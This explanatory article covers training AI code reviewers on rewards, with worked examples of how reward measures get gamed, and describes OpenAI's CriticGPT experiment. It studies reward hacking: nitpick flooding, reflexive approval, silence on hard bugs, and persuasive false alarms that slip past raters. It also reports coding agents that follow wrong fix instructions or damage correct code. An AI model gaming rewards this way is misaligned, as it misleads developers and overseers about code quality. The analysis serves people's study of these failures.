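# Training language models to review code, and how review rewards are gamed

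## What an AI code reviewer does and how it is trained

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before the change joins the shared code. Many software companies and open-source projects do it in some form, and at Google essentially every change goes through it. In recent years, language models, AI systems that generate text and code, have taken over part of this work. GitHub, a website where programmers store code and propose changes to it, offers an AI reviewer called Copilot code review. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, it accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site.

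Companies train AI code reviewers in much the same way as other language models. The model writes reviews, each review receives a score, and training makes high-scoring reviews more likely. Nobody has a formula for a good review, so developers score reviews by what human raters think of them, whether programmers act on them, whether bugs turn up afterwards, or how closely they resemble reviews written by people. A model can improve its score on any of these measures without getting better at reviewing code.

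### One pull request, from submission to merge

A small example that GitHub made up for a blog post, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), shows where scores can come from. The code and its two bugs are GitHub's, but the people and what happens to them are added here for illustration.

A programmer working on an online catalogue wants product pages to load faster. She changes the function that looks up a product so that it keeps a copy of each product in a cache (a fast temporary store) for 60 seconds. Then she opens a pull request, a set of changes proposed for review before it joins the project. Reviewers see the diff, the lines her change adds, removes or alters.

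Her change has two bugs. The cache takes lifetimes in milliseconds and she passed it 60, so every copy expires almost immediately and the cache has almost no effect. The second bug involves the function that renames products, which she didn't change. That function updates the database but not the cached copy, so a visitor can still see the old name after a product is renamed.

An AI reviewer posts three comments on her diff. It points out the wrong time unit, warns that the product page will crash when someone requests a product that does not exist, and asks for a docstring, a line of documentation at the top of the function.

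She agrees about the unit. GitHub lets reviewers attach an exact edit to a comment, and she applies this one with one click. The crash warning is wrong, because a different file already checks for missing products and returns a "not found" page. She explains this in a reply and closes the comment. Since August 2026, GitHub (2026) has let people who close a Copilot comment give a reason ("Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect"), and she picks "Incorrect". She adds the docstring because it takes only ten seconds. The reviewer looks at the new version and approves it, and she merges it.

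Three weeks later, a shopkeeper renames a product and complains that the old name stayed on the page for most of a minute. The fix to the time unit had exposed the renaming bug, because hardly anyone could have noticed a stale copy when copies lasted only 60 milliseconds. A colleague traces the fault and opens a second pull request that clears the cached copy whenever a name changes. Until then, nothing in the record of the original review showed that it had failed.

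### Comments and verdicts

The AI reviewer gave the programmer a set of comments and a verdict, which either approved or rejected the change. On GitHub, a human reviewer submits a review as "Approve", "Request changes", or "Comment", which gives no verdict. A project's administrators can require approvals before anyone merges a change. At Google, reviewers approve a change by marking it LGTM, "looks good to me". Some changes also need consent from an owner of that part of the code and from someone Google has certified in the programming language's style.

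AI reviewers have mostly left comments rather than approvals. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot leaves a "Comment" review by default. This began to change in September 2026, when GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. The assessment has no effect by itself, but administrators can allow Copilot to submit approvals that count towards the required number, and can restrict this to certain files.

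The difference matters for training because comments and approvals get very different feedback. A comment tends to get an answer within hours, and the answer concerns that comment in particular. An approval gets no answer, because the author merges and moves on. On the day of the merge, approving the catalogue change looked exactly like approving a sound one. The reviewer can also do well on one output and badly on the other, as it did here when it caught the unit error but approved code that still had a bug.

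### A diff alone, or the whole repository

The crash warning was a reasonable guess for a reviewer that had only the diff. The new code can return nothing when a product is missing, and the check that handles this is in a file the change didn't modify. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an account of how OpenAI trained its code reviewer, that most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model the diff and perhaps a little surrounding code. This is the fastest approach, but it leaves out how a change interacts with the rest of the program.

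The alternative is an agent, a model that works in steps, calling tools and reading the results before it decides what to do next. It can search the whole repository (all the project's files), and some agents can also run the code. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes the procedure in Copilot's current instructions. The agent starts from the diff and forms a specific question, searches for files that bear on it, reads only the relevant lines, and then decides. In the catalogue case, the question would be whether any code that uses the lookup function fails when the function returns nothing. The agent would search for the function's name, find the check in the product page's code, and drop the warning. Whatever the agent opens stays in its working context, so reading more files makes the review more expensive and can distract the agent.

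Running the code would help catch the bug that the reviewer missed. If a short test looked up a product, renamed it and immediately looked it up again, the second lookup would return the old name.

One product can operate in both settings. If the service that runs Copilot's agent features fails, GitHub generates the review without them. So a false-alarm rate measured on diffs alone may be a poor estimate of the same model's rate when it can search a repository.

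### Precision, recall and comments not worth making

The crash warning is a false alarm, a comment that reports a problem the code does not have. Some papers call this a hallucinated bug. The docstring request is a nitpick, a comment that is correct but too minor to be worth the author's attention. The term comes from programmers. Google's *How to write code review comments* suggests that reviewers put "Nit" in front of small points so that nobody mistakes them for requirements. The author technically should fix these points, but doing so will not make much difference.

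Precision is the share of reported problems that are real. In the catalogue review, two of the three comments are correct but only one identifies a bug, so precision is 67% if every correct comment counts and 33% if only bugs count. Published studies also differ in what they count, and some count a comment as real only if it matches a list of issues drawn up beforehand.

Recall is the share of known bugs that the reviewer reports. Here it is 50%, one bug out of two. On the day of the merge, when people knew of only one bug, the same review would have had a recall of 100%. Recall therefore depends on the list of known bugs, which somebody has to compile. *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GitHub's test collection draws on human reviewers, analysis tools, AI models and follow-up code changes. Many studies combine precision and recall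 into their harmonic mean, the F1 score. With precision at 33% and recall at 50%, F1 is 40%.

Raising precision can lower recall, as GitHub's own version of the example shows. Three AI reviewers read the same change independently. All three report the unit error, two report the renaming bug, and one reports the imaginary crash. Publishing everything gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 67%. Requiring at least two reviewers to report a problem removes the false alarm and keeps both bugs. Requiring all three keeps precision at 100% but loses the renaming bug, so recall drops to 50%.

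How much precision to trade for recall depends on what comments cost the people who read them. Trębacz and colleagues write the value of a finding as

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where the terms marked C are the cost that a correct finding saves, the cost of checking it, and the damage a false alarm does. Some made-up numbers, in minutes, show the consequence. A crash warning with an even chance of being right might save 60 minutes if it is, take 10 to check, and do 20 minutes' worth of damage to the author's trust if it is wrong. Its value is 30 − 10 − 10, or 10 minutes. A docstring request that is certainly right, saves one minute and takes two to deal with has a value of minus one. On these numbers a speculative warning is worth posting and a true remark is not.

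Precision and recall don't measure everything that code review is for. Google's engineers say they value review more for making sure other people can understand a change than for catching errors. A docstring may well be useful in a library that fifty people maintain but only add clutter to someone's private notebook.

### From imitation to rewards

Training starts with a general language model that has already processed a lot of code. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on diffs paired with human reviewers' comments, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those comments more probable, one fragment of a word at a time. The model learns to imitate the reviewers, including their mistakes. If the human who reviewed the catalogue change asked for a docstring and overlooked the renaming bug, the model learns to do the same. Fine-tuning doesn't distinguish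 good comments from bad ones unless someone has sorted the examples first.

Reinforcement learning works from scores instead of examples. The model writes a review, the review receives a number, the reward, and the weights shift to make well-rewarded reviews more likely. When the reward is supposed to reflect human opinion, asking a person about every review would take far too long, so developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. Typically they show raters two reviews of the same change and ask which is better. The reward model assigns each review a number $r$, and its training fits those numbers so that the probability of a rater preferring review A to review B is

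$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the rater is expected to pick either review half the time, and if A scores one point higher, the rater is expected to pick A about 73% of the time. The reward model learns from the raters' preferences. If none of them noticed that the renaming bug was real, their ratings won't train the model to favour a review that reports it.

Two algorithms for updating a model's weights based on rewards come up repeatedly in this field. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. It divides an output's probability under the new weights by its probability under the old ones, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. In practice, PPO also trains a value function, another network that predicts the reward, to estimate whether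 an output did better than expected, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value function. The model writes several reviews of the same change. Each review's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than expected, is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Leaving out the value function saves memory, but developers often generate far more samples per prompt than with other methods, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

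Suppose the reward is one point for each real bug and minus one for each false alarm, and the model writes four reviews of the catalogue change. The first reports both bugs and scores 2. The second reports only the unit error and scores 1. The third reports both bugs and the imaginary crash, and also scores 1. The fourth reports the unit error and the imaginary crash, and scores 0. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first review more likely and the fourth less likely. If all four reviews had missed the renaming bug, none would have scored higher for finding it, so the update would not have encouraged the model to look for it.

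### Where the reward comes from, and how it goes wrong

The rewards in use come from four sources. Human ratings are judgements of a review or comment by paid raters or by users who click a thumbs-up. Developers' responses are what the code's author did about each comment, such as applying the edit to the time unit or marking the crash warning "Incorrect". Later bug fixes, like the pull request that cleared the cached copy, show what a review missed, but they arrive weeks afterwards or never. Computed scores are produced automatically. For example, the system in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) rewards a comment that resembles the expected one or that a second model can turn into a working edit.

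A company may collect such signals without training a model on them directly. GitHub says it uses reactions and closing reasons to improve its product, which could just mean choosing between two versions of the instructions. Keeping the version with the better numbers would still push the reviewer toward whatever improves those numbers, though more slowly than direct training.

Reward hacking, or gaming the reward, means raising the measured reward through behaviour that doesn't serve the reward's purpose. It differs from an ordinary error, such as the crash warning, which would lower the reviewer's score under most rewards. Suppose the reward is the share of comments that the author acts on. The catalogue review scored two out of three by this measure. If it had made a second docstring request in place of the crash warning, it would probably have scored three out of three, and the renaming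 bug would still have gone through. A model can learn to do this without intending to cheat, because training reinforces whatever happened to score well. Trębacz and colleagues warn of a similar risk for models that write code, which may learn overly cautious or stylised output that frustrates users if they over-optimize against an automated checker.

The design of the rewards suggests that code reviewers could fail in three ways, though it cannot show how often training produces these failures. The first is nitpick flooding, in which the reviewer posts many minor comments because the reward counts comments that authors accept, or points that the review covers. The second is reflexive approval, in which the reviewer approves changes at a high rate whether or not they contain a flaw. A single case cannot expose this, because a reviewer that read the catalogue change with some care approved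 it, and one that approves everything would have done the same. The third is missing serious bugs while reporting easy ones. The unit error was easy to find because the name of the cache setting ends in "ms" and the name of the value she passed to it ends in "SECONDS". The renaming bug was harder because the reviewer had to consider how her new cache affected a function that she had never edited.

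## What each review reward pays for

A model can game a reward when a review can score high without being useful. Finding such cases requires a measure of a review's value, and Trębacz and colleagues' expression for the value of a comment can serve as one.

### When a comment is worth posting

In shorter notation, with $p$ for the chance that a comment is correct, $S$ for the cost it saves, $V$ for the cost of verifying it and $F$ for the cost of a false alarm, the value of a comment is

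$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

The saving is the harm the bug would have done if nobody had commented. It is large for a bug that would have reached users and close to zero for one that the project's automated tests would have caught ten minutes later. In a talk about the same work, Trębacz asked for reviewers that complement such tests instead of repeating them. Every comment takes time to verify, including the correct ones. She also said that several times she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and discovered only after an hour of digging that the reviewer was right. The false-alarm term covers the harm a wrong comment does beyond the time spent checking it, mainly that programmers trust the next comment less. The reviewer has to estimate $p$ before anyone has checked the comment.

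A comment is worth posting if its value is above zero, which happens when

$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

This threshold depends on who reads the comments. OpenAI also runs automated checks while it trains models to write code. No programmer reads those results, so $V$ and $F$ are close to zero and almost any suspicion is worth raising. This fits the approach of Trębacz and colleagues, who accept over-sensitive checks during training but put precision ahead of recall in the reviewer that programmers use.

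A reviewer's value is roughly the sum of the values of its comments. The sum is only approximate because the harms of individual comments probably interact (the thirtieth false alarm in a week does more harm than the first). A bug that the reviewer never mentions adds zero to the sum, so the reviewer loses only the value it would have gained by reporting the bug.

### Four reviewers and 100 pull requests

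This example and its numbers are invented. A team opens 100 pull requests, and 20 of them contain one serious bug each. Four AI reviewers read all 100.

The thorough reviewer makes 40 bug claims, each on a different pull request. Sixteen are true and 24 are false alarms on correct changes. The nitpicker makes 300 comments, all correct but trivial, and authors act on 210 of them. The cautious reviewer makes five bug claims, all true. The silent reviewer approves everything without comment. Authors fix every real bug a reviewer reports and ignore every false alarm.

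Net value counts 10 units saved for each true bug claim and 0.1 for each nitpick. It subtracts 0.5 for checking each comment and 1 more for each false alarm. The thorough reviewer therefore gets 160 for its 16 bugs, minus 20 for 40 checks and 24 for its false alarms, for a net value of 116.

Verdict accuracy is the share of pull requests on which the reviewer blocks a flawed change or approves a sound one. Only bug claims block a merge here. The thorough reviewer blocks 16 flawed changes and approves 56 sound ones, so it scores 72%.

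| Reward | Thorough | Nitpicker | Cautious | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted comments | 16 | 210 | 5 | 0 |
| Resolution rate | 40% | 70% | 100% | undefined |
| Recall | 80% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Verdict accuracy | 72% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Net value | 116 | −120 | 47.5 | 0 |

The thorough reviewer is by far the most valuable, but it has the lowest verdict accuracy and the lowest resolution rate among the reviewers that have one. The nitpicker does more harm than good, yet it scores by far the highest on accepted comments.

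Training shifts a single model in small steps towards whatever scores better, rather than choosing among the four reviewers. It is therefore useful to compare the rewards by their threshold, meaning how likely a bug claim must be to be correct before posting it raises the score. With the costs above, a claim is worth posting if its chance of being correct is above about 14% (1.5 / 11 ≈ 0.136). Most of the rewards in the table set a different threshold.

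### Accepted comments and nitpick flooding

If the reward is the number of accepted comments, any comment with some chance of acceptance raises the expected score, and no comment lowers it. An extra nitpick adds 0.7 on average, because authors act on 70% of nitpicks, while a bug claim as reliable as the thorough reviewer's adds 0.4. Nitpicks are also far easier to produce, since nearly every file lacks a docstring somewhere and few files contain a serious bug.

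The model can exploit this without finding fewer bugs. If the thorough reviewer keeps its 40 claims and adds the nitpicker's 300 comments, its accepted comments rise from 16 to 226, while its net value falls from 116 to −4. It finds the same 16 bugs, but the programmers now have to pick them out of 340 comments.

Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) rank commercial reviewers in *CodeReviewBench* by whether developers on public GitHub projects act on their suggestions. (Most of the authors work at Martian, the company that maintains the benchmark, and two work for vendors whose products it scores.) They argue that flooding backfires because developers ignore trivial suggestions, which lowers the reviewer's precision. That depends on developers ignoring them, and in the example they accept 70%, a higher rate than the thorough reviewer gets for its bug claims. Fixing a nitpick often takes less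 time than arguing about it, as with the ten-second docstring in the catalogue review. The benchmark has a partial safeguard, since the model that judges developers' responses is told to skip most changes that only affect formatting.

### The resolution rate and the missed bug

A resolution rate is the number of comments that authors acted on divided by the number that the reviewer posted. A bug that the reviewer did not mention is in neither count. The cautious reviewer missed 15 bugs and still scores five out of five, as it would however many it missed.

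Under this reward, a new comment raises the expected reward only if its chance of being acted on is higher than the reviewer's current rate. The cautious reviewer's rate is 100%, so any comment it is unsure of lowers its expected reward. Suppose it suspects a problem in a sixth pull request and has an even chance of being right. Posting the claim would add 4 to its expected net value but lower its expected resolution rate from 100% to about 92%. The reward therefore discourages any claim that is worth posting but less certain than the reviewer's average.

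Those claims are disproportionately about hard bugs, since a reviewer can rarely be as sure about something like the catalogue's renaming bug as about a wrong time unit. A model trained on the resolution rate should therefore increasingly report easy bugs and stay quiet about hard ones. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the strength of the effect in practice depends on how well the model can tell its correct suspicions from its incorrect ones.

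Nitpicks also inflate the resolution rate. When the thorough reviewer added 300 of them, its rate rose from 40% to 66%.

The table's undefined entry is the score for a review with no comments, and training that scores each pull request separately needs a rule for that case. Scoring such a review as zero rewards the reviewer for posting at least one safe nitpick on every sound change. If it scores 100% instead, no review with comments can do better. Leaving these reviews out of the average lets the reviewer stay silent without penalty whenever it is unsure.

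Adding a recall term helps only if somebody else finds the missed bugs. Zhang and colleagues combine precision with recall, but they measure recall only against the issues that developers fixed after the review. They acknowledge that this leaves out issues missed by both the developer and the reviewer. In the invented example, where authors fix only what the reviewer mentions, every reviewer that comments would get 100% recall. Pooled over all the pull requests, the F1 scores would be 57% for the thorough reviewer, 82% for the nitpicker and 100% for the cautious one. The problem is less severe in real projects, because authors and human colleagues find some bugs themselves.

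Developers' responses still carry some information about comment quality. Zhang and colleagues had experts assess 150 comments without seeing how developers had reacted. Across 11 products, the experts' accuracy ratings and the precision computed from developers' actions had a rank correlation of 0.69. But a correlation across existing products is weak evidence of what happens after a model has trained on the measure, because training rewards any comment that developers act on, even one that experts would judge inaccurate.

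### Recall and too many claims

Recall does rank the thorough reviewer first, but it also gives a perfect score of 100% to a reviewer, not shown in the table, that lists ten conceivable bugs on every pull request and so catches all 20 real ones. That reviewer raises 980 false alarms and has a net value of −1,280. Recall doesn't penalize false alarms, so the bar for posting a comment is again zero. Zhang and colleagues note that rewarding precision alone encourages silence, while rewarding recall alone encourages verbosity.

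Two training experiments outside code review have measured this. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models at Alibaba to compare two answers, critique them and pick the better one. When they rewarded a model for the share of a human critic's points it reproduced, it learned to write too many critiques. Its reward rose, but its benchmark performance fell.

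In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions and rewarded it for covering the points on a prepared list. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the share of statements that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%, and the answers became almost four times as long. A stronger model acting as judge chose them over the original model's answers only 3.1% of the time. The reward has the same form as recall against a list of known bugs, though medical answers are very different from comments on a diff. *Sphinx* (2026), a paper on training code reviewers, warns that longer comments may satisfy more checklist items, so it adds a control on length.

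### Verdict accuracy and reflexive approval

The silent reviewer gets 80% of its verdicts right without reading anything, because 80% of the changes are sound. The thorough reviewer gets 72%.

Verdict accuracy penalizes wrongly blocking a change as much as wrongly approving one, so blocking raises the expected score only when a change is more likely flawed than not. The thorough reviewer's claims are right 40% of the time, so blocking a change over one lowers its expected accuracy, even though a claim needs only a 14% chance of being right to be worth a programmer's attention. A model that starts out like the thorough reviewer can improve by blocking less. If it can learn to tell its true claims from its false ones, it will end up like the cautious reviewer; otherwise, the best it can do is approve everything.

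This score ignores comments, so a reviewer who nitpicks and one who says nothing get the same score if their verdicts match. A correct verdict can also rest on bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that when their models chose correctly between two answers, 20–30% of those choices came with flawed critiques, judged against critiques written by humans. Such mismatches were very rare in mathematics. They attribute the difference to guessing, since a model can guess one of two options but can hardly guess the answer to a mathematics problem. Approving or rejecting a pull request is also a choice between two options, so a model could guess that too.

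### What moves when the assumptions change

These measures depend heavily on the share of changes that are flawed. Suppose the same 20 bugs were spread over 400 pull requests, so that 5% were flawed instead of 20%, and each reviewer behaved as before on flawed and sound changes. The thorough reviewer would still find 16 bugs but would now raise 114 false alarms, so its resolution rate would drop from 40% to 12% although its skill had not changed. The silent reviewer's verdict accuracy would rise to 95%, against 70.5% for the thorough one. The thorough reviewer's net value would fall to −19 while the cautious reviewer's stayed at 47.5. This change in ranking is correct, because the cautious reviewer is the better choice when so few changes are flawed.

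Suppose instead that 40 of 100 changes are flawed. The thorough reviewer now has the highest verdict accuracy, 74%, compared with 70% for the cautious reviewer and 60% for the silent one. So the same reward can favour careful review on a project with many bugs and reflexive approval on a well-tested one. Computing accuracy separately for flawed and sound changes, then averaging the two, could fix this. The thorough reviewer would then score 75%, the cautious one 62.5% and the silent one 50%, whatever the share of flawed changes. But this requires knowing which changes were flawed, including the ones that everybody approved.

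An 80% recall is optimistic for the thorough reviewer. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of review agents on known defects, reports that the strongest agent detected only about one-third of them. If the thorough reviewer found seven of the 20 bugs and still raised 24 false alarms, its net value would be 30.5, less than the cautious reviewer's 47.5. It has to find at least nine to come out ahead, so favoring recall over precision makes sense only when a reviewer finds enough additional bugs to outweigh its additional false alarms.

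The assumption that authors ignore every false alarm is also optimistic. A reader of LWN, a news site about Linux, objected in April 2026 that people treat false alarms as wasteful but safe, when developers may introduce new bugs by acting on them. Suppose authors act on half of the thorough reviewer's 24 false alarms, changing code that was fine. This raises both rewards, with accepted comments going from 16 to 28 and the resolution rate from 40% to 70%.

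Authors accepting comments that were not worth making is a bigger worry when the author is an AI agent. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) finds that code models follow incorrect repair instructions even when they can identify those instructions as incorrect if asked separately, and *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes agents that damage correct work after a false accusation. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues had a simulated user ask the coding agents Codex and Claude Code to refactor small, already clean programs ten times in a row, meaning to reorganise the code without changing what it does. The agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns, although most of the improvement in code quality came on the first turn. The simulated user was deliberately unreasonable, and "refactor this further" is vaguer than a review comment, but an agent this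 willing to edit will accept many comments that were not worth making. A reviewer trained on its responses would learn that nearly everything it writes is useful.

### Raters who cannot check

Human ratings avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on what the author did, but they require the rater to tell a true claim from a false one. Trębacz said in her talk that OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to evaluate comments, and that even they found it hard to judge whether a comment about someone else's code was correct.

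Some more invented numbers illustrate the effect on the reward. A rater properly investigates one comment in five and approves it only if it is true. She judges the other four by how convincing they sound and approves 90% of comments judged this way. A true comment then has a 92% chance of approval and a false one 72%. If the reward counts approvals, the thorough reviewer can expect 32, more than half of them for its 24 false alarms.

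The reviewer could improve this score by investigating more carefully, gaining 20 percentage points for each false claim it replaced with a true one. It could also improve the score by writing more persuasively. If better wording raised the approval of unchecked comments from 90% to 100%, every comment, true or false, would gain 8 points without any investigation. How much a model would rely on wording depends on how often raters check and how hard the bugs are to find. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that language models often reject correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can lead them to justify wrong decisions with persuasive explanations that don't reflect the code.

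Ratings also share the resolution rate's blind spot, because a rater who overlooks a bug won't mark down a review that overlooks it too.

### Bugs that turn up later

A later bug fix is the only signal that directly concerns missed bugs, but it can take weeks to arrive. Reinforcement learning needs a score soon after the model writes its review, and the model's developer may have replaced it by the time the fixes arrive. Whether an author acts on a comment is a much quicker signal, but Zhang and colleagues say even that is too slow to use directly. They suggest training a second model to predict how a developer would respond. The reviewer would then be trained on those predictions, including the wrong ones.

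The record also covers only the bugs that somebody found. Suppose users would run into 12 of the 20 bugs within a year and never notice the other eight, perhaps because those are security holes that nobody has exploited yet. The silent reviewer, which lets everything through, would have a record of 12 later fixes. So would a reviewer that caught exactly the eight unnoticed bugs. A reward based on later fixes would score the two the same, although the second reviewer's net value is 76 and the silent reviewer's is zero.

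It is also hard to credit the right comment. When a comment prevents a bug, there is no later fix to show that the comment helped. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests at OpenAI later needed bug fixes, and call this consistent with the reviewer letting fewer defects escape. They do not attribute the drop to particular comments, and changes in the company's tests, staff or coding tools over the same period could also have contributed. When a fix does reveal a missed bug, someone must still trace the bug to the change that caused it. Even if the score for a whole review is correct, training methods such as GRPO apply the same advantage to every word of it. If a review with one excellent warning and four nitpicks scores well, the update makes all five comments more likely. Over many reviews, the undeserved credit for nitpicks averages out unless longer reviews tend to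 identify more real bugs, but later fixes are too rare to score many reviews.

### Repairs and what they require

Counting accepted comments treats a comment about a docstring the same as one about a serious bug, so one might weight each accepted comment by its severity. With 10 points for a bug and 0.1 for a nitpick, the thorough reviewer scores 160, the cautious one 50 and the nitpicker 21. This ranking looks right, but it depends on who assigns the severity. If 15 of the nitpicker's 210 accepted comments (7%) are wrongly labelled as serious, it scores 169.5 and wins. A reviewer that labels its own comments would be rewarded for making these errors. Independent labels can also be disputed. Zhang and colleagues examined a list of 136 issues in 50 pull requests and concluded that such a list penalises any reviewer whose threshold for a serious problem differs from the annotators'. How much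 harm a bug would have done depends on the project, which the company that trains the reviewer may never see. Trębacz and colleagues partly address this by letting each team write its own guidelines for the reviewer.

Severity weights also don't penalize false alarms. A fixed penalty per comment would discourage both false alarms and nitpicks, but adding only that to the count of accepted comments never makes the thorough reviewer score highest. The nitpicker scores highest up to a penalty of about 0.69, the cautious reviewer between there and 1, and the silent reviewer above 1. The thorough reviewer loses points for its 24 false alarms, while the 16 bugs it finds still earn no more than nitpicks would.

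Combining weights with a per-comment penalty works much better. The thorough reviewer then wins at any penalty up to about 3.1. At a penalty of 4, the thorough reviewer would score zero and the cautious reviewer would win with 30. To set the penalty, the owner needs to know how much of a programmer's time each comment takes, which ordinary project records don't show. They show when a programmer closed a comment, but that could be ten seconds or an hour after she started thinking about it.

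A more selective penalty would apply only to unnecessary comments. Ryu and colleagues tried something similar with their medical answers. Adding two general checklist items, one against unnecessary content and one against errors, barely helped, and the judge preferred the resulting answers only 4.3% of the time. Scoring every statement for necessity and correctness, and combining those scores with coverage, raised that to 68% and lowered coverage only slightly. Necessity was harder to grade, and the grading model agreed less well with stronger models on whether a statement was necessary (a correlation of 0.53) than on whether it was correct (0.70). When Wang and colleagues replaced recall with an F1 score, their model eventually learned to repeat the same critique, and they had to tell the grader to look for repetition.

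The same difficulty affects the definitions in *CR-Bench* (2026), a code review test meant to expose reviewers that achieve high recall by posting many comments. It sorts comments into bug hits, valid suggestions and noise, and counts insignificant remarks as noise. The nitpicker's 300 comments would therefore have a usefulness rate of 0% if the grader considered them insignificant, and 100% if it considered them valid suggestions.

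The remaining repair is to penalise the reviewer for each reference bug it misses, and it is the only one of the three that discourages silence. If the reward is accepted comments minus a penalty for each missed bug, the thorough reviewer outscores the nitpicker once the penalty per missed bug exceeds the reward for about 12 accepted comments. If the owner's list contains only half of the bugs, and the thorough reviewer finds 80% of those, the penalty has to be twice as large. The reward also needs a penalty for false alarms, or the reviewer that lists ten conceivable bugs on every change will score highest.

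Penalizing false alarms causes a problem when the list of known bugs is incomplete, because a reviewer in training loses points for reporting a real bug that isn't on the list. In the 50 pull requests that Zhang and colleagues examined, at least three independent families of tools raised the same concern in 41 cases where the list did not include it. Tools can share a mistake, but inspection showed that many of these concerns were real bugs, including an off-by-one error that ten tools had reported.

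Longer lists of known issues can help, depending on who extends them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) points out that lists based on human reviewers' comments can penalise valid findings, and that adding issues found by language models does not reveal the bugs that language models miss. A model trained to review code against such a list is not penalised for missing those bugs, and may lose points for finding one.

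## Training on human ratings: the CriticGPT experiment

Human raters reward a convincing false alarm whenever they can't check it. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by having the raters plant bugs in the code, so that they knew at least one thing a good review should mention. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how the company used this method to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. A critique is a set of comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the code.

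OpenAI built CriticGPT to review ChatGPT's answers, not pull requests. ChatGPT is trained partly on the ratings of paid contractors, who were finding its mistakes harder to spot as it improved, and the critic was meant to help them. The idea came from earlier work on prose. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. The CriticGPT results are a poor measure of what AI reviewers can do now, because the models date from 2024 and the answers with planted bugs averaged about 400 tokens (word fragments), with no other files to consult. The experiment still matters because it shows in detail how a reward based on human ratings affected a critic.

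### Planting a bug

The contractors started with code that ChatGPT had written. In the paper's example, a user asks for a Python function that makes a list of n lists, and ChatGPT creates n separate empty lists with `[[] for _ in range(n)]`. The contractor changes this to `[[]] * n`, which creates one empty list and refers to it n times. The two results look identical when printed, but in the contractor's version, an item added to the first list appears in all of them.

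The contractor writes a comment explaining the bug, as if she had caught it in code review. She then checks that the bug isn't too easy to find by having an AI critic review the altered code three times. The critic should miss the bug at least once. In the illustration, the critic complains that the name `n_lists` is not very descriptive, which is a nitpick, and overlooks the shared list.

This check is lenient because a critic with an 80% chance of catching a bug has about an even chance of missing it at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49), and OpenAI did not strictly enforce the rule. Even so, McAleese and colleagues say it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also upgraded the contractors' critic twice while collecting data, so much of the data had to contain bugs that ChatGPT missed, and much of it bugs that an early CriticGPT missed. They describe the altered answers as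 the large majority of the training data, although their token counts imply about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones.

Code with a known bug may also contain bugs that nobody has noticed. In the illustration, a function called `reverse_list` also returns `input_list[:-1:]`, which drops the last item and leaves the rest in their original order. The paper doesn't mention this bug, and it may be a slip in the drawing, but a critique that reported only this bug would count as having missed the planted one.

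### From ratings to a trained critic

The contractor who planted the bug then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from her own explanation. She rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one "fake problem", meaning a false alarm?
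- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the other three?

The reward model learned to predict only the contractors' overall ranking of the critiques. Their other answers were useful for measuring critics, but affected the reward only by influencing that ranking. OpenAI told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks. It set no explicit penalty for a nitpick or a false alarm, so each contractor decided how to weigh false alarms against real bugs.

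The reward model was trained on all the critique comparisons and on as much ordinary ChatGPT rating data as the computing budget allowed. The critic was then trained with PPO to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

A contractor who planted a bug knows whether a critique has found it, but if the critique also includes a claim that the function fails on negative numbers, she has to work out whether that is true. So the reward should be much more reliable for catching the planted bug than for avoiding false alarms.

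### Searching for a longer critique

OpenAI also used the reward model after training, in a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. The procedure makes the critic comment on more passages than it otherwise would and uses the reward model to discard poor attempts.

The procedure begins a critique with the marks that open a quoted passage, which forces the critic to pick some code and comment on it. The critic writes four continuations, and the reward model selects the best two. The procedure then opens another quotation at the end of each, and the critic writes four continuations of both, making eight. After two more rounds of eight there are 28 critiques. The winner is the one with the highest value of

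$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of highlighted passages and $\lambda$ is the length modifier, a number that OpenAI sets.

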